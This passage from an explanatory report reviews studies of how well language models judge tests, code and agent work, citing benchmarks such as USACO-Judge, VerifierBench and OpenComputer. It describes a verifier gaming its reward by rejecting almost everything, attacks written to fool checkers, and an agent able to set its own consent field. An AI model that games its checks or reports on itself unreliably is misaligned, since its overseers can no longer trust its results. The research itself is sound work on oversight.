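| Assert that some flush has occurred | Pass | Pass |

To expose the fault, Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes after a write, called `flush()` and checked for a new flush. The developer's fix and both Devstral patches passed, but both copies of Qwen's patch failed. Another check, which Gao had chosen before seeing the outcomes, also separated the correct patches from the wrong one. Qwen's patch also raises an exception when writing to an output object that accepts text but has no `flush()` method, which used to work.

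The official test is even less strict than it appears from the table. When Gao removed the `flush()` call from the test, the correct patches still passed, apparently because Python flushes the stream when it discards the wrapper.

Django's test is a valid fail-to-pass test, but it gives the same results for Qwen's wrong patch and Devstral's correct one. No rule based on those results alone can distinguish the two patches. A verifier also has to consider what else could make the assertion true. A model might do that by reading the test, because the assertion doesn't check whether the flush came from the line that requests it.

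This is one issue and one distinct wrong patch. It shows that a real project's test can have this gap but gives no rate.

### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A verifier that judges coverage has to determine both whether a test passed and what passing establishes. Gao tested this on two models, using 16 checks from nine groups of tasks. Each model judged every check with the record complete and with it missing, and with and without the issue text, for a total of 128 outputs. Each output had to contain a verdict, correct facts and no claims beyond what the evidence allowed.

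The models delivered 122 verdicts, all correct, but only 95 of the 128 outputs also stated the facts and their scope correctly. Another 16 misreported facts, and 11 had the facts right but claimed too much. In the flush case, an output would claim too much if it concluded from the passing test that calling `flush()` works. A benchmark that checked only the delivered verdicts would have given these models a perfect score, even though more than a fifth of those verdicts came with a faulty account of the evidence.

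A model can also have the facts it needs and still fail to give the correct verdict. In an earlier experiment on 13 tasks, Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses under one condition, but gave the correct verdict in only 32 of those 40. In the other eight, it wrongly declined to decide.

The numbers are small and many of the outputs concern the same tasks, so 95 of 128 isn't a general success rate. Gao is also keeping the experimental archive private for now, which makes the results hard for others to check. The study is still good reason not to treat a correct verdict as proof that the model understood the test.

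### How well do models judge a test suite?

Developers of training data have reason to automate this judgement because they have far more tests than people can read. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 807,693 coding tasks from changes on GitHub, each with an executable check that has to meet the fail-to-pass requirement. A check could meet it without running the program, by searching the source for text from the fix, so a model inspects the checks and rejects any that do this.

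Some of the remaining tests didn't match their task descriptions. To find them, Chen and colleagues built a quality judge, an agent that receives the description, the software environment, the test scripts and sometimes the developer's patch. It reached 78.72% accuracy on tasks that people had labelled. That figure alone doesn't show whether the judge mostly erred by approving bad tasks or by rejecting good ones.

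*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same team at Alibaba, gives a more useful breakdown. It describes a judge of the same design, which explores the project by opening files and running commands, typically for 24 to 37 turns. The judge assesses separately whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. The final answer is the majority of three or five attempts.

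The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher for clarity (91% to 95%) than for matching tests (75% to 81%). In the table, precision is the share of approved test suites that matched the description, and recall is the share of matching suites that the judge approved.

| Version of the judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, three votes | 74.0% | 78.7% | 76.3% |
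| Qwen-Max, three votes | 73.5% | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen-Max, five votes | 72.7% | 85.1% | 78.4% |
| Qwen-Max, three votes, with examples | 78.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, three votes, with examples and the developer's patch | 75.9% | 87.2% | 81.2% |

About a quarter of the test suites that the judge approved didn't match the task. The 78.72% from *SWE-Universe* appears again here as both the precision and the recall of the version with examples, so the earlier "accuracy" may be the same result.

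The human-labelled set seems to be small. The simplest counts that fit all these percentages include 47 matching suites. If those counts are right, the version with examples approved 47 suites, 37 of them correctly. With the developer's patch added, the judge approved 54 suites, 41 of them correctly, so it made four more correct approvals and three more wrong ones. A difference of a few suites is weak support for the conclusion in *The Verification Horizon* that the patch meaningfully helps the judge. The patch also wouldn't be available for a new request, since nobody has written the solution yet.

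These scores also don't fully show whether a model can judge coverage, because the judge's instructions distinguish tests that are stricter than the request from tests that are more lenient, but the published score only records whether the tests match. In one mismatched task, the description is just "do-while loop", but the tests also require two operators. In another, the reported bug is that a physics package can't be imported without an optional library, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations. A judge could be good at spotting excess requirements and poor at spotting missing tests, and still get the same score. There is some reason to suspect this, because in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the review that relied on AI agents named weak coverage as the main problem less often than the human engineers did.

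### Which requirements can a program check?

Some requirements can't be adequately tested. Suppose the user also wants a clear error message when the `since` date is invalid. A test can confirm that a message appears and contains certain words, but it can't determine whether the message is clear. If a model doesn't distinguish between the two, it may report that the tests cover the requirement when they check only the message's presence and wording.

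*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can tell which conditions a fixed procedure can settle and which need judgement. Rhodes broke rules into single conditions and asked Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to label 832 conditions from six sources. For example, a fixed procedure can settle "Logs are retained for twenty-four months", but "the disclosure is adequate" needs judgement. None of the material consists of software feature requests, so the results are only indirect evidence about coding.

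On obvious cases, the models agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.92 and 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). On conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o and Opus sent many checkable conditions to a judge, whereas Llama and Sonnet more often treated matters of judgement as checkable.

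The results were more worrying for the rules that a deployed credit agent had to follow, which all four models tended to label as checkable by a program. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o labelled 71% as checkable, Sonnet 62%, Llama 46% and Opus 29%. Even when all four agreed that a condition was checkable, they were wrong in seven of 41 cases.

One rule forbids the agent from setting a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. A program that checks the field would only show what the agent claimed, because the agent writes the field itself. A coding agent that reports its own test results creates a similar problem.

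This evidence is thin. The credit agent supplied only 73 conditions, and their reference labels come from a grading method recorded in the rule set. Rhodes counts 24 conditions as needing judgement, but the grading method marks 20 of those as needing both a program and a judge. If those 20 were counted as checkable, only four judgement conditions would remain. For the regulatory text, a language model assigned the reference labels.

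Rhodes repeated the test on 53 whole FINRA rules that one person had labelled without seeing the models' answers. The models again disagreed with one another, with kappa between 0.34 and 0.48, but they no longer tended to claim too much. They called only 3% to 18% of the judgement rules checkable, and missed 45% to 85% of the rules that a program could check. So the disagreement looks fairly robust, but whether the models claim too much or too little depends on the material.

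The models are also mostly old. Rhodes later added a small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which classified 92% of the credit agent's judgement conditions as checkable. This suggests reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem, but the result is weak evidence about the best current models.

Given longer instructions with a decision procedure and worked examples, the models agreed on 71 regulatory conditions that had previously divided them, but the agreed answer was right only 57.7% of the time. Always answering "checkable" would have been right for 74.6% of those conditions. A different set of equally correct examples raised the accuracy of the new agreements to 75.9%, so accuracy depended heavily on which examples the prompt included.

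Rhodes then tried to avoid relying on the models' opinions by having a model write a check for each condition. The system accepts a check only if it reads fields that the agent can't write, its result changes when someone alters those fields, and its result stays the same when someone merely rewords the record. Altering the fields resembles mutation testing, but it changes the evidence instead of the program. The system accepted checks for 20 of the credit agent's 73 conditions, but three of those 20 actually needed judgement. Three errors in 20 is hardly better than the seven in 41 from unanimous agreement. A check can also pass all these tests and still verify only part of its rule. For example, one obligation had three clauses, and its check covered only one of them.

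## How accurately do models judge finished work?

Models judge finished work more often than they judge the tests for it. In published trials, their accuracy ranges from little better than guessing to above 90%. Newer models are much more accurate, but accuracy also depends on how the mistakes got into the code and how the prompt is worded.

### Older models that only read the code

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight models as verifiers that only read the code, using CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python functions with tests. They first removed 46 of the 230 Java problems and 40 of the 230 Python problems, because either the reference solution failed the tests or a function that did nothing useful passed them.

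Each of the eight models read a description and one function, written by a person or by one of the models, and judged whether the function was correct. The test included 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions. GPT-4-turbo, now several generations old, was the best judge.

| GPT-4-turbo's verdicts | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct functions accepted | 72% | 46% |
| Wrong functions accepted | 50% | 35% |

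By the odds formula from the first section, GPT-4-turbo's approval multiplies the odds that a function is correct by about 1.4 in Java and 1.3 in Python, which is almost no evidence. The smaller models were generally worse. Results were broadly similar across four prompts and on a subset of functions that depend only on code the judge could see.

Crupi and colleagues inspected 15 false accepts and 15 false rejects from each model. In 37% of the false accepts, the judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing null check that the description required. In another 32%, it lacked information about other parts of the project that the function needed to use. Ambiguous descriptions accounted for 27%, and it seems unfair to count those against the judge.

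The most common cause of false rejects, at 33%, was that the judge criticised statements that weren't in the function or reported that it lacked features it had. In 19% of cases, the judge misunderstood the code. Some judges rejected working code because it was inefficient. In a few cases, the judge correctly rejected code that faulty tests had passed.

GPT-4-turbo also rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which pass their tests. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. The human functions may instead be harder to judge because they cover every problem, while the models' correct solutions presumably come mostly from the easier ones.

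A further experiment used two variants of each of 332 functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had correctly accepted. One variant contained a small injected bug. The other behaved exactly like the original but was written slightly differently, for example with a `while` loop instead of a `for` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, so its earlier approval often depended on details that don't affect behaviour.

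The model also rejected at least 88% of the functions with injected bugs, although it had accepted half of the wrong Java functions in the main trial. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the injected bugs were in functions the model had already judged correctly. Even so, a bug added to working code is probably much easier to spot than a mistake a worker makes while writing the code. A low false-accept rate on injected bugs therefore doesn't show that a model can reliably check an agent's patches.

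### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, relied largely on injected bugs, and found that the main problem was false rejects. They used over 700 short Python tasks from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), each with a correct and a buggy solution. Five models judged every solution without running it. Jin and Chen tried three prompts:

- The direct prompt asks only for yes or no.
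- The second prompt asks for yes or no, then a short explanation.
- The full prompt asks for yes or no and, if the answer is no, an explanation and a corrected program.

On HumanEval, the three commercial models gave these results:

| Model and error | Direct | With explanation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, correct code rejected | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o, buggy code accepted | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
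| Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct code rejected | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, buggy code accepted | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, correct code rejected | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, buggy code accepted | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |

This tradeoff can be worse than it looks from the percentages. On MBPP, the full prompt cut GPT-4o's false accepts from 19 to almost none but raised its false rejects from 184 to 451, adding about 14 false rejects for each false accept it avoided.

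Mistral Small 3.1 didn't fit this pattern on HumanEval. When it had to explain its verdicts, it rejected correct code slightly less often and accepted buggy code more than twice as often. Small differences between prompts mean little, because two sets of results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the full prompt give false-reject rates of 36.0% and 46.0% on HumanEval.

The experiment doesn't test whether reasoning makes models worse judges. All three prompts require the verdict first, so any written explanation comes too late to inform it. The full prompt also includes an instruction to provide a fix if the verdict is "no", which may hint that there is something to fix.

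Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejects. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the code would fail. In 14.1%, it invented a requirement. In most of the others, it claimed a boundary error that wasn't there or misread the task. Some of these rejections may be more justified than they seem, because the reference labels treat the original solution as correct even if the task description permits another reading. This could partly explain why, with the direct prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP solutions, more than twice its rate on HumanEval.

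When the models correctly rejected buggy code, they usually described the symptom well but were less reliable about the cause. GPT-4o compared their explanations with the known bugs and judged that they had identified the right type of bug in 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

Jin and Chen also tried using the model's proposed fix as evidence. Their filter runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passes and the fix either changes nothing or breaks something, the filter reverses the rejection. Averaged over the five models, this cut false rejects from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while false accepts rose slightly for most models. However, the filter uses the same tests that the correct solutions are supposed to pass. The experiment is good evidence that a test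 suite can correct a verifier that only reads code, but it doesn't show how well the filter would work without one.

### Choosing the better of two programs

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave judges an easier task. The judge reads one correct and one incorrect response to a programming-contest problem and must choose between them, with no option to call a tie. The benchmark has 5,352 such pairs, and the responses are new programs, repairs of broken programs, or single test cases. Most came from models that were strong at the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the mistakes are often subtle.

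Of the 26 models tested, those that produce a long chain of reasoning before answering did much better than the others. Even the small Qwen3-8B outperformed judges of up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically for judging. Reasoning before a verdict therefore seems to help, whether or not justifying it afterwards does.

Swapping the order of the two responses could change accuracy substantially, so Jiang and colleagues present each pair in both orders and average the results. They also found that comparing the responses directly worked better than scoring each one separately and choosing the one with the higher score.

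A pairwise choice measures whether a judge can tell better from worse when exactly one response is correct. An accept-or-reject decision also requires a threshold for what is good enough, and pairwise accuracy contains no information about where a judge would set it. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each program separately, then picks at random if both verdicts are the same. With a and b again standing for the shares of correct and wrong outputs that it accepts, its expected pairwise accuracy is

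1/2 + (a − b)/2

On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, a lenient judge that accepts 95% of the correct programs and 45% of the wrong ones would score 75%. So would a strict judge that accepts half of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones. If they were used as release gates, the lenient judge would let through nearly half of the wrong programs, while the strict judge would block half of the correct ones.

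A pairwise judge has to choose one program even when both are wrong. CodeJudgeBench doesn't test that case because it keeps only problems that have both a correct and an incorrect response. Its scores are therefore more useful for choosing among several patches than for deciding whether to deliver one.

### Verdicts that come with a failing input

A verifier can support a rejection with a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both the verdicts and the counterexamples. Their benchmark, USACO-Judge, contains 900 C++ programs for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Five models and five human programmers wrote the programs, a third of which are correct. The incorrect ones range from near misses to programs that fail most of the official tests.

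The verifier sees the problem and one program. If it rejects the program for anything other than a failure to compile, it must also supply a short script that prints an input. A separate judging system checks that this input obeys the problem's rules, then runs the program and a reference solution on it. The verifier never sees the official tests, the reference solution or the outcome of that check.

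Deng and colleagues also trained a verifier, ARBITER, from the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It can write and run code in a sandbox before giving a verdict. The strongest commercial models in the trial, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered in a single attempt without tools. In the table, verdict accuracy is measured over all programs, and counterexample success is the share of wrong programs for which the verifier supplied a valid input that made the program fail. The easy tier has 270 programs and the hard tier has 630.

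| Verifier | Could run code | Verdict accuracy, easy | Verdict accuracy, hard | Counterexample success, easy | Counterexample success, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | No | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | No | 66.4% | 64.6% | 32.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes | 85.6% | 65.3% | 79.4% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 96.3% | 77.6% | 92.8% | 65.3% |
| ARBITER | Yes | 94.2% | 84.5% | 96.6% | 79.4% |
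| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 94.8% | 82.4% | 94.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 94.4% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 92.0% |

These results are far better than GPT-4-turbo's, and the wrong programs are real attempts rather than working code with injected bugs. But a verifier that rejected everything would be right two thirds of the time, so the accuracies make the models look better than they are. On the hard tier, GPT-5.5 makes about 72% fewer errors than that verifier would, ARBITER about 53% fewer and Claude Opus 4.8 about 47% fewer. The untrained Qwen model does slightly worse than rejecting everything, even with tools.

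The strong models still reject a lot of correct code. On the hard tier, GPT-5.5 accepted 80% of the correct programs and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 68%. They rarely accepted wrong programs. Of the programs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 91% were correct, which implies that it accepted only about 4% of the wrong ones. The worker was right one time in three. If it had been right one time in ten, the same error rates would mean that only about 70% of the programs GPT-5.5 accepted were correct.

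Running code clearly helped the two models that Deng and colleagues tested with and without tools. On the easy tier, tools raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 75% to 96%. On the hard tier, GPT-5.5 did better without tools than any other verifier did with them, but the models differ too much for that comparison to isolate the effect of tools. It is unknown how well GPT-5.5 would do with a sandbox.

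Deng and colleagues also used UOJ-Bench, a benchmark built from submissions to a programming site. Its harder part contains 1,046 programs that passed the site's standard tests before a user found an input that made them fail, so each is a false accept by a fixed test suite. GPT-5.5 found failing inputs for 77.0% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 for 67.1% and ARBITER for 50.7%. This is strong evidence that a model can catch errors that a fixed suite misses, although the models may have seen some of the site's public material in training.

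Counterexamples matter especially on UOJ-Bench because all of its programs are wrong, so a verifier could get perfect verdict accuracy by rejecting everything. The untrained Qwen model rejected more of the harder programs without tools than with them (87.6% versus 67.4%), but it found counterexamples for far fewer (10.9% versus 31.5%).

Another result supports the earlier warning that a stronger worker's mistakes may be harder to catch. On other coding benchmarks, ARBITER accepted 3.6% of the wrong programs written by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 6.3% of those written by a stronger 235-billion-parameter one. It accepted about 88% of the correct programs from each model.

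### What a counterexample proves

A verifier can prove a program wrong by finding one valid input that breaks it, but failing to find one doesn't prove the program correct, because the verifier may not have tried the right input. For one problem about sums in a grid, ARBITER compared the program with a simple brute-force solution on 100,000 random inputs, timed a very large case and checked the boundaries before accepting it. The program was correct and these checks were good evidence of that, but they couldn't rule out a failure on an untested input.

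A failed search for a counterexample is stronger evidence that a program is correct when the verifier is better at finding counterexamples. GPT-5.5 found them for 92% of the wrong programs on the hard tier. At that rate, if two thirds of the programs are wrong, as in USACO-Judge, and the verifier searches every program, about 14% of the programs with no counterexample found would be wrong. The share would be 29% at ARBITER's rate and 52% at the rate of the untrained Qwen model with tools.

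This asymmetry affects how a verifier can be trained. ARBITER's reward for each verdict on a training program was at most 1.00, apart from small adjustments. Correctly rejecting a wrong program earned only 0.05, and supplying an input that made the program fail earned another 0.75. Most of the remaining 0.20 was for producing an input that ran and obeyed the rules. Correctly accepting a program earned the full 1.00 without further evidence, because no single input can prove a program correct.

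Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for a correct verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could earn a high reward by rejecting most programs. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it almost stopped using its tools.

A counterexample found by a model can show that the official tests accepted an incorrect program. ARBITER found inputs that broke two USACO programs that had received full marks. One contained a loop whose running time grew with the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows. The official tests evidently had no group large enough to matter, but the program exceeded the time limit when ARBITER put all 200,000 cows in one group. The other program used zero to mean "no minimum recorded", although zero is also a legal minimum, and a 14-byte input made it wrongly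 report that a problem had no solution.

The proof requires knowing which inputs are legal and what the correct output is. For USACO-Judge, experienced programmers wrote an input checker for each of the 39 problems, and the organisers supply reference solutions. An ordinary feature request comes with neither. A verifier could run the budget program's new export on an expense dated 01/05/2026 and show that the row is missing. That proves a fault only if the program should accept the bank's date format, which someone has to establish from the request or the user's data.

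A working counterexample is a good sign that the verifier's diagnosis is right, but it also doesn't prove it. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses and judged 83% correct. Where ARBITER had reported a counterexample for a program that compiled, the input broke the program for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the incorrect or empty ones. Of the 65 incorrect diagnoses, 37 claimed a bug in a program that had received full marks and offered no valid counterexample. Asking for a working input would expose this kind of overcorrection.

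### The cost of fewer false accepts

One way to make a verifier safer is to penalise it during training for accepting wrong work. Deng and colleagues compared two training runs that differed only in whether they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each false accept. On the hard tier, the penalty raised precision, the share of accepted programs that were correct, from 77.8% to 81.0%, but lowered recall, the share of correct programs that were accepted, from 76.7% to 62.9%.

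The hard tier has 210 correct and 420 wrong programs, so these percentages correspond to the following counts:

| Hard tier | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 161 | 132 |
| Correct programs rejected | 49 | 78 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 46 | 31 |
| Wrong programs rejected | 374 | 389 |

The penalty prevented 15 false accepts and caused 29 more false rejects. That ratio is much better than GPT-4o's on MBPP, but total errors still rose from 95 to 109. Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how harmful each type of error is. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final ARBITER and don't claim that either setting is best for every use.

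### Coded checks and a model judge on desktop tasks

Contest programs read and print text, so a verifier that runs them can see everything relevant. Desktop work is harder to observe. *OpenComputer* compares coded checks and a model judge against human verdicts on 120 recorded attempts at desktop tasks. The coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 attempts (94%), and the model judge matched it on 95 (79%).

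Both methods used the same checklist for each task. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where agreement was 97.3% for the coded checks and 92.2% for the judge. Tasks in the full benchmark average about seven checks, and one misjudged item can change the verdict on the whole task.

The judge read the worker's log to find the steps that seemed most relevant, then examined screenshots from those steps. Some of the evidence was barely visible or missing from the images. In one spreadsheet task, the worker had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in adjacent cells but typed both words into one, and the screenshot looked almost right. In a terminal task, the decisive evidence was an error line and a missing output file, which a screenshot may not show. Other easily missed mistakes include formatting the wrong selection and changing a field in a partly hidden panel.

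A better model wouldn't necessarily overcome these limits on what the judge could observe. A verifier with tools to open the spreadsheet or list the files would have the same evidence as the coded check. The trial therefore compares two sources of evidence as much as it compares code with a model.

The developers had also repaired some of the coded checks. They ran an agent on 450 simpler calibration tasks and compared each check's result with a model's verdict. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The developers attributed 76 of those disagreements to faulty checks and repaired 68. One check for the photo program darktable looked for tags in the wrong database, so it reported four satisfied requirements as failures. The model judge had correctly concluded from the screen that the tags were there.

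On the same 120 tasks, the coded checks agreed with people 85.2% of the time before the repairs and 94.1% afterwards. Their lead over the judge grew from about seven tasks, which could be chance, to 18. Most of the final lead therefore came from debugging the checks, with help from a model judge.

The calibration tasks were separate from the benchmark but used the same applications, so the checks had been tuned on similar work. The developers also applied the repair procedure to a random selection of finished benchmark tasks. That selection may have included some of the 120 tasks, which would make the 94% slightly too high. A team that writes coded checks for a new application will probably get a result closer to the earlier figure until it has tested and repaired them.

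The choice of tasks also favours code. *OpenComputer* excludes 17 generated tasks because each had at least one requirement that needed visual judgement. In a diagram, for example, code can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes. The screenshot could be better evidence there.

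## How reliable are checks that a model writes itself?

The coded checks in *OpenComputer* matched human judgments far more often after their developers repaired them. When a model writes a separate checker for each task, there may be too many checkers for anyone to inspect. Each checker stays fixed once written, so if the model misread the request, the checker applies that misreading to every output.

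Writing a checker is harder in one respect than doing the task, because a checker has to accept every valid answer, including those its author wouldn't have chosen, while a worker needs only one. In the budget program, a worker could add the `since` filter to the export command or to the database query that supplies it. A model that would have edited the export command might write a checker that requires a change to that file. That checker would always reject a correct patch to the query.

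### Testing checkers on many valid answers

Yin and colleagues designed VerifierBench to expose this kind of error as well as false accepts. Its 222 tasks come from six agent benchmarks and fall into three types:

- In 95 tool-call tasks, the checker inspects which functions the worker called and with what arguments.
- In 80 state tasks, it inspects the worker's actions or their results, such as changes to a database.
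- In 47 code tasks, all from SWE-bench Verified, it receives a patch and a copy of the repository.

Each checker judges a set of hidden solutions, 4,993 in total. The 1,566 valid ones are the 222 reference solutions, 840 cosmetic variants and 504 solutions that use a different implementation or sequence of steps. The 3,427 invalid ones are 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished work and near misses, and 798 deliberate attacks on the checker.

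For each task, Yin and colleagues calculate the percentage of valid solutions that the checker accepts and the percentage of invalid solutions that it rejects. Averaging these over all tasks gives the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR). The main score is a rescaled form of balanced accuracy, the mean of the two:

score = TPR + TNR − 100

A perfect checker scores 100. A checker that always returns the same verdict scores 0, even though one that rejected every solution would have an ordinary accuracy of 69%. If every run returns a verdict, the score is 100(a − b) in the notation of the first section.

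Nineteen models wrote checkers in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The models' scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1. Each model's checkers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones, so every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than accepting valid ones. The table lists five of the 19 models.

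| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Acceptance by one of GPT-6 Astra's checkers is therefore much stronger evidence that an output is correct than rejection is that it's wrong. If a worker were right half the time, about 93% of the outputs these checkers accepted would be correct, but about 26% of the outputs they rejected would also be correct.

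The results varied widely by type of task. On tool-call tasks, the models accepted 79% of valid solutions on average, and eight of the 19 were better at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. The average acceptance rate fell to 40% on code tasks, but the best models did much better. Kimi K3, for example, accepted 80% of valid patches and rejected 98% of invalid ones. On state tasks, the average was 28%, and no model accepted even half of the valid solutions.

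Unusual solutions explain only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted 57% of the alternative solutions, but only 69% of the reference solutions (154 of 222). Most of the checkers that failed would have failed even on the reference solution.

The harness also matters. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the highest of all 36 combinations of model and harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. Reasoning settings also differed between harnesses, so these changes can't be attributed to the software alone. Yin and colleagues didn't generate the checkers repeatedly to measure chance variation, so small gaps in the ranking could be due to chance.

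### Checkers that reject everything

Most of the false rejects come from checkers that reject every solution, valid or not. In records for nine of the models, these checkers produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejects.

In a separate batch of 222 checkers that GPT-6 Astra wrote at low reasoning effort, 75 rejected everything. The published averages imply that the other 147 were quite good:

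| Checkers | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 75 all-reject checkers | 0% | 100% |
| Other 147 checkers | About 97% | About 92% |
| All 222 | 64% | 95% |

A checker that rejects everything never makes a false accept, so it looks safe when only false accepts are counted. Such checkers also lower the average false-accept rate, which is 5% across all 222 checkers but about 8% among those that ever accept anything.

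The same problem affects the results for attacks. Checkers accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of the attack cases, depending on the model, but a low rate can also come from a checker that rejects valid work. On the code tasks, GPT-5.1's checkers rejected every valid patch as well as every attack.

One solution known to be correct is enough to catch a checker that rejects everything. The model has no such solution when it writes the checker, so it has to create one to test it with.

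### A permitted query missing from the list

Yin and colleagues traced one failure in detail. In a banking task from τ²-bench, the worker has to submit a card application for a customer and record the reason for a closure. The worker may also look up the customer's history of disputed payments, using a read-only query whose name is in the public list of tools.

GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote a checker that was supposed to catch unrelated changes to the bank's records. The checker rejected any operation that wasn't on its allowlist, a list of tools that the worker may use. The model left the dispute-history query off this list. All nine valid solutions used that query, which changes nothing, so the checker rejected all nine as containing an "Unrelated or unsupported mutation" without examining the bank's records.

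The model did test its checker on a solution that was meant to pass, but that test failed for a different reason. The checker needed to replay the solution in the banking environment, and the model had already used all the environment runs it was allowed. The model wrote that it hadn't finished testing and submitted the checker anyway.

More runs wouldn't have been enough to reveal the gap in the allowlist, because the model's test solution also left out the dispute-history query and could have passed anyway. The model wrote both the list and the test from the same incomplete idea of what a worker might do.

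Yin and colleagues found similar mistakes in 16 of GPT-6 Astra's checkers. Eight of these, including the one in the banking example, had never accepted a valid test solution. The other eight had passed the model's tests, but those tests used only solutions that the faulty condition allowed. For example, one checker for a Django task rejected patches that changed any file named `__init__.py`. The model tested it on a fix in `query.py`, which passed, but all four hidden valid patches changed an `__init__.py` file that contains ordinary source code.

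In a different harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote another checker for the same Django task. This one protected the test files without banning that file name. It accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones, so the ban wasn't needed to catch any of those errors. Yin and colleagues chose these cases from known failures, so the cases can show how checkers go wrong but not how common each mistake is.

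Telling the model to reason harder didn't help much. It changed GPT-6 Astra's score by about half a point in one harness and lowered it by 1.3 points in the other. At high effort, the model often used up its runs on exploration. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks in one harness, it had used all 20 runs before it wrote the first version of the checker.

Generated checkers can also be too lenient. For a task that asked for one change to a user's profile, Claude Opus 4.8's checker accepted all six valid solutions but also 12 of the 18 invalid ones. It didn't adequately check that the worker had left the user's name and email address unchanged.

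### Auditing the benchmark's own checks

To score a generated checker, Yin and colleagues needed reliable labels for the hidden solutions. They labelled each solution as valid or invalid when they constructed it, then audited both their labels and the original benchmark's check in six ways:

1. They ran the original check on every solution and compared its verdicts with their labels.
2. They reran it from the same starting state to confirm that its verdicts didn't change.
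3. They linked each recorded verdict to the exact solution and version of the check that produced it.
4. They looked for solutions to the same task that gave a checker identical information but had opposite labels.
5. They confirmed that the hidden solutions would expose a checker that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference solution.
6. They removed or weakened one condition at a time in the original check and confirmed that the verdict on at least one hidden solution changed.

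The audit excluded 45 of the 267 initial tasks because of defects in the original benchmarks, including all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench. For 35 of those 37, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Another task's check could pass even when the browser it needed had failed to start, and the last task's check gave inconsistent verdicts on the same solution. Of the other eight excluded tasks, five were tool-call tasks whose answer keys contradicted their own rules about optional arguments, and three were SWE-bench tasks with errors in how the benchmark reads test results.

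A label can still be wrong after a clean audit. The sixth test is a form of mutation testing, so it can't reveal a requirement missing from both the original check and the labels.

### Better instructions for the model

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent some of these failures with Veritas, a harness built for writing checkers. It adds three things to the general-purpose harness OpenCode:

- a list of the evidence that the checker will receive, with instructions not to invent criteria for anything that evidence can't show
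- a searchable library of 19,603 professional, airline and banking rules, for tasks where the checker sees the worker's messages
- nine principles for writing checkers, such as judging outcomes instead of implementation details and using the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong

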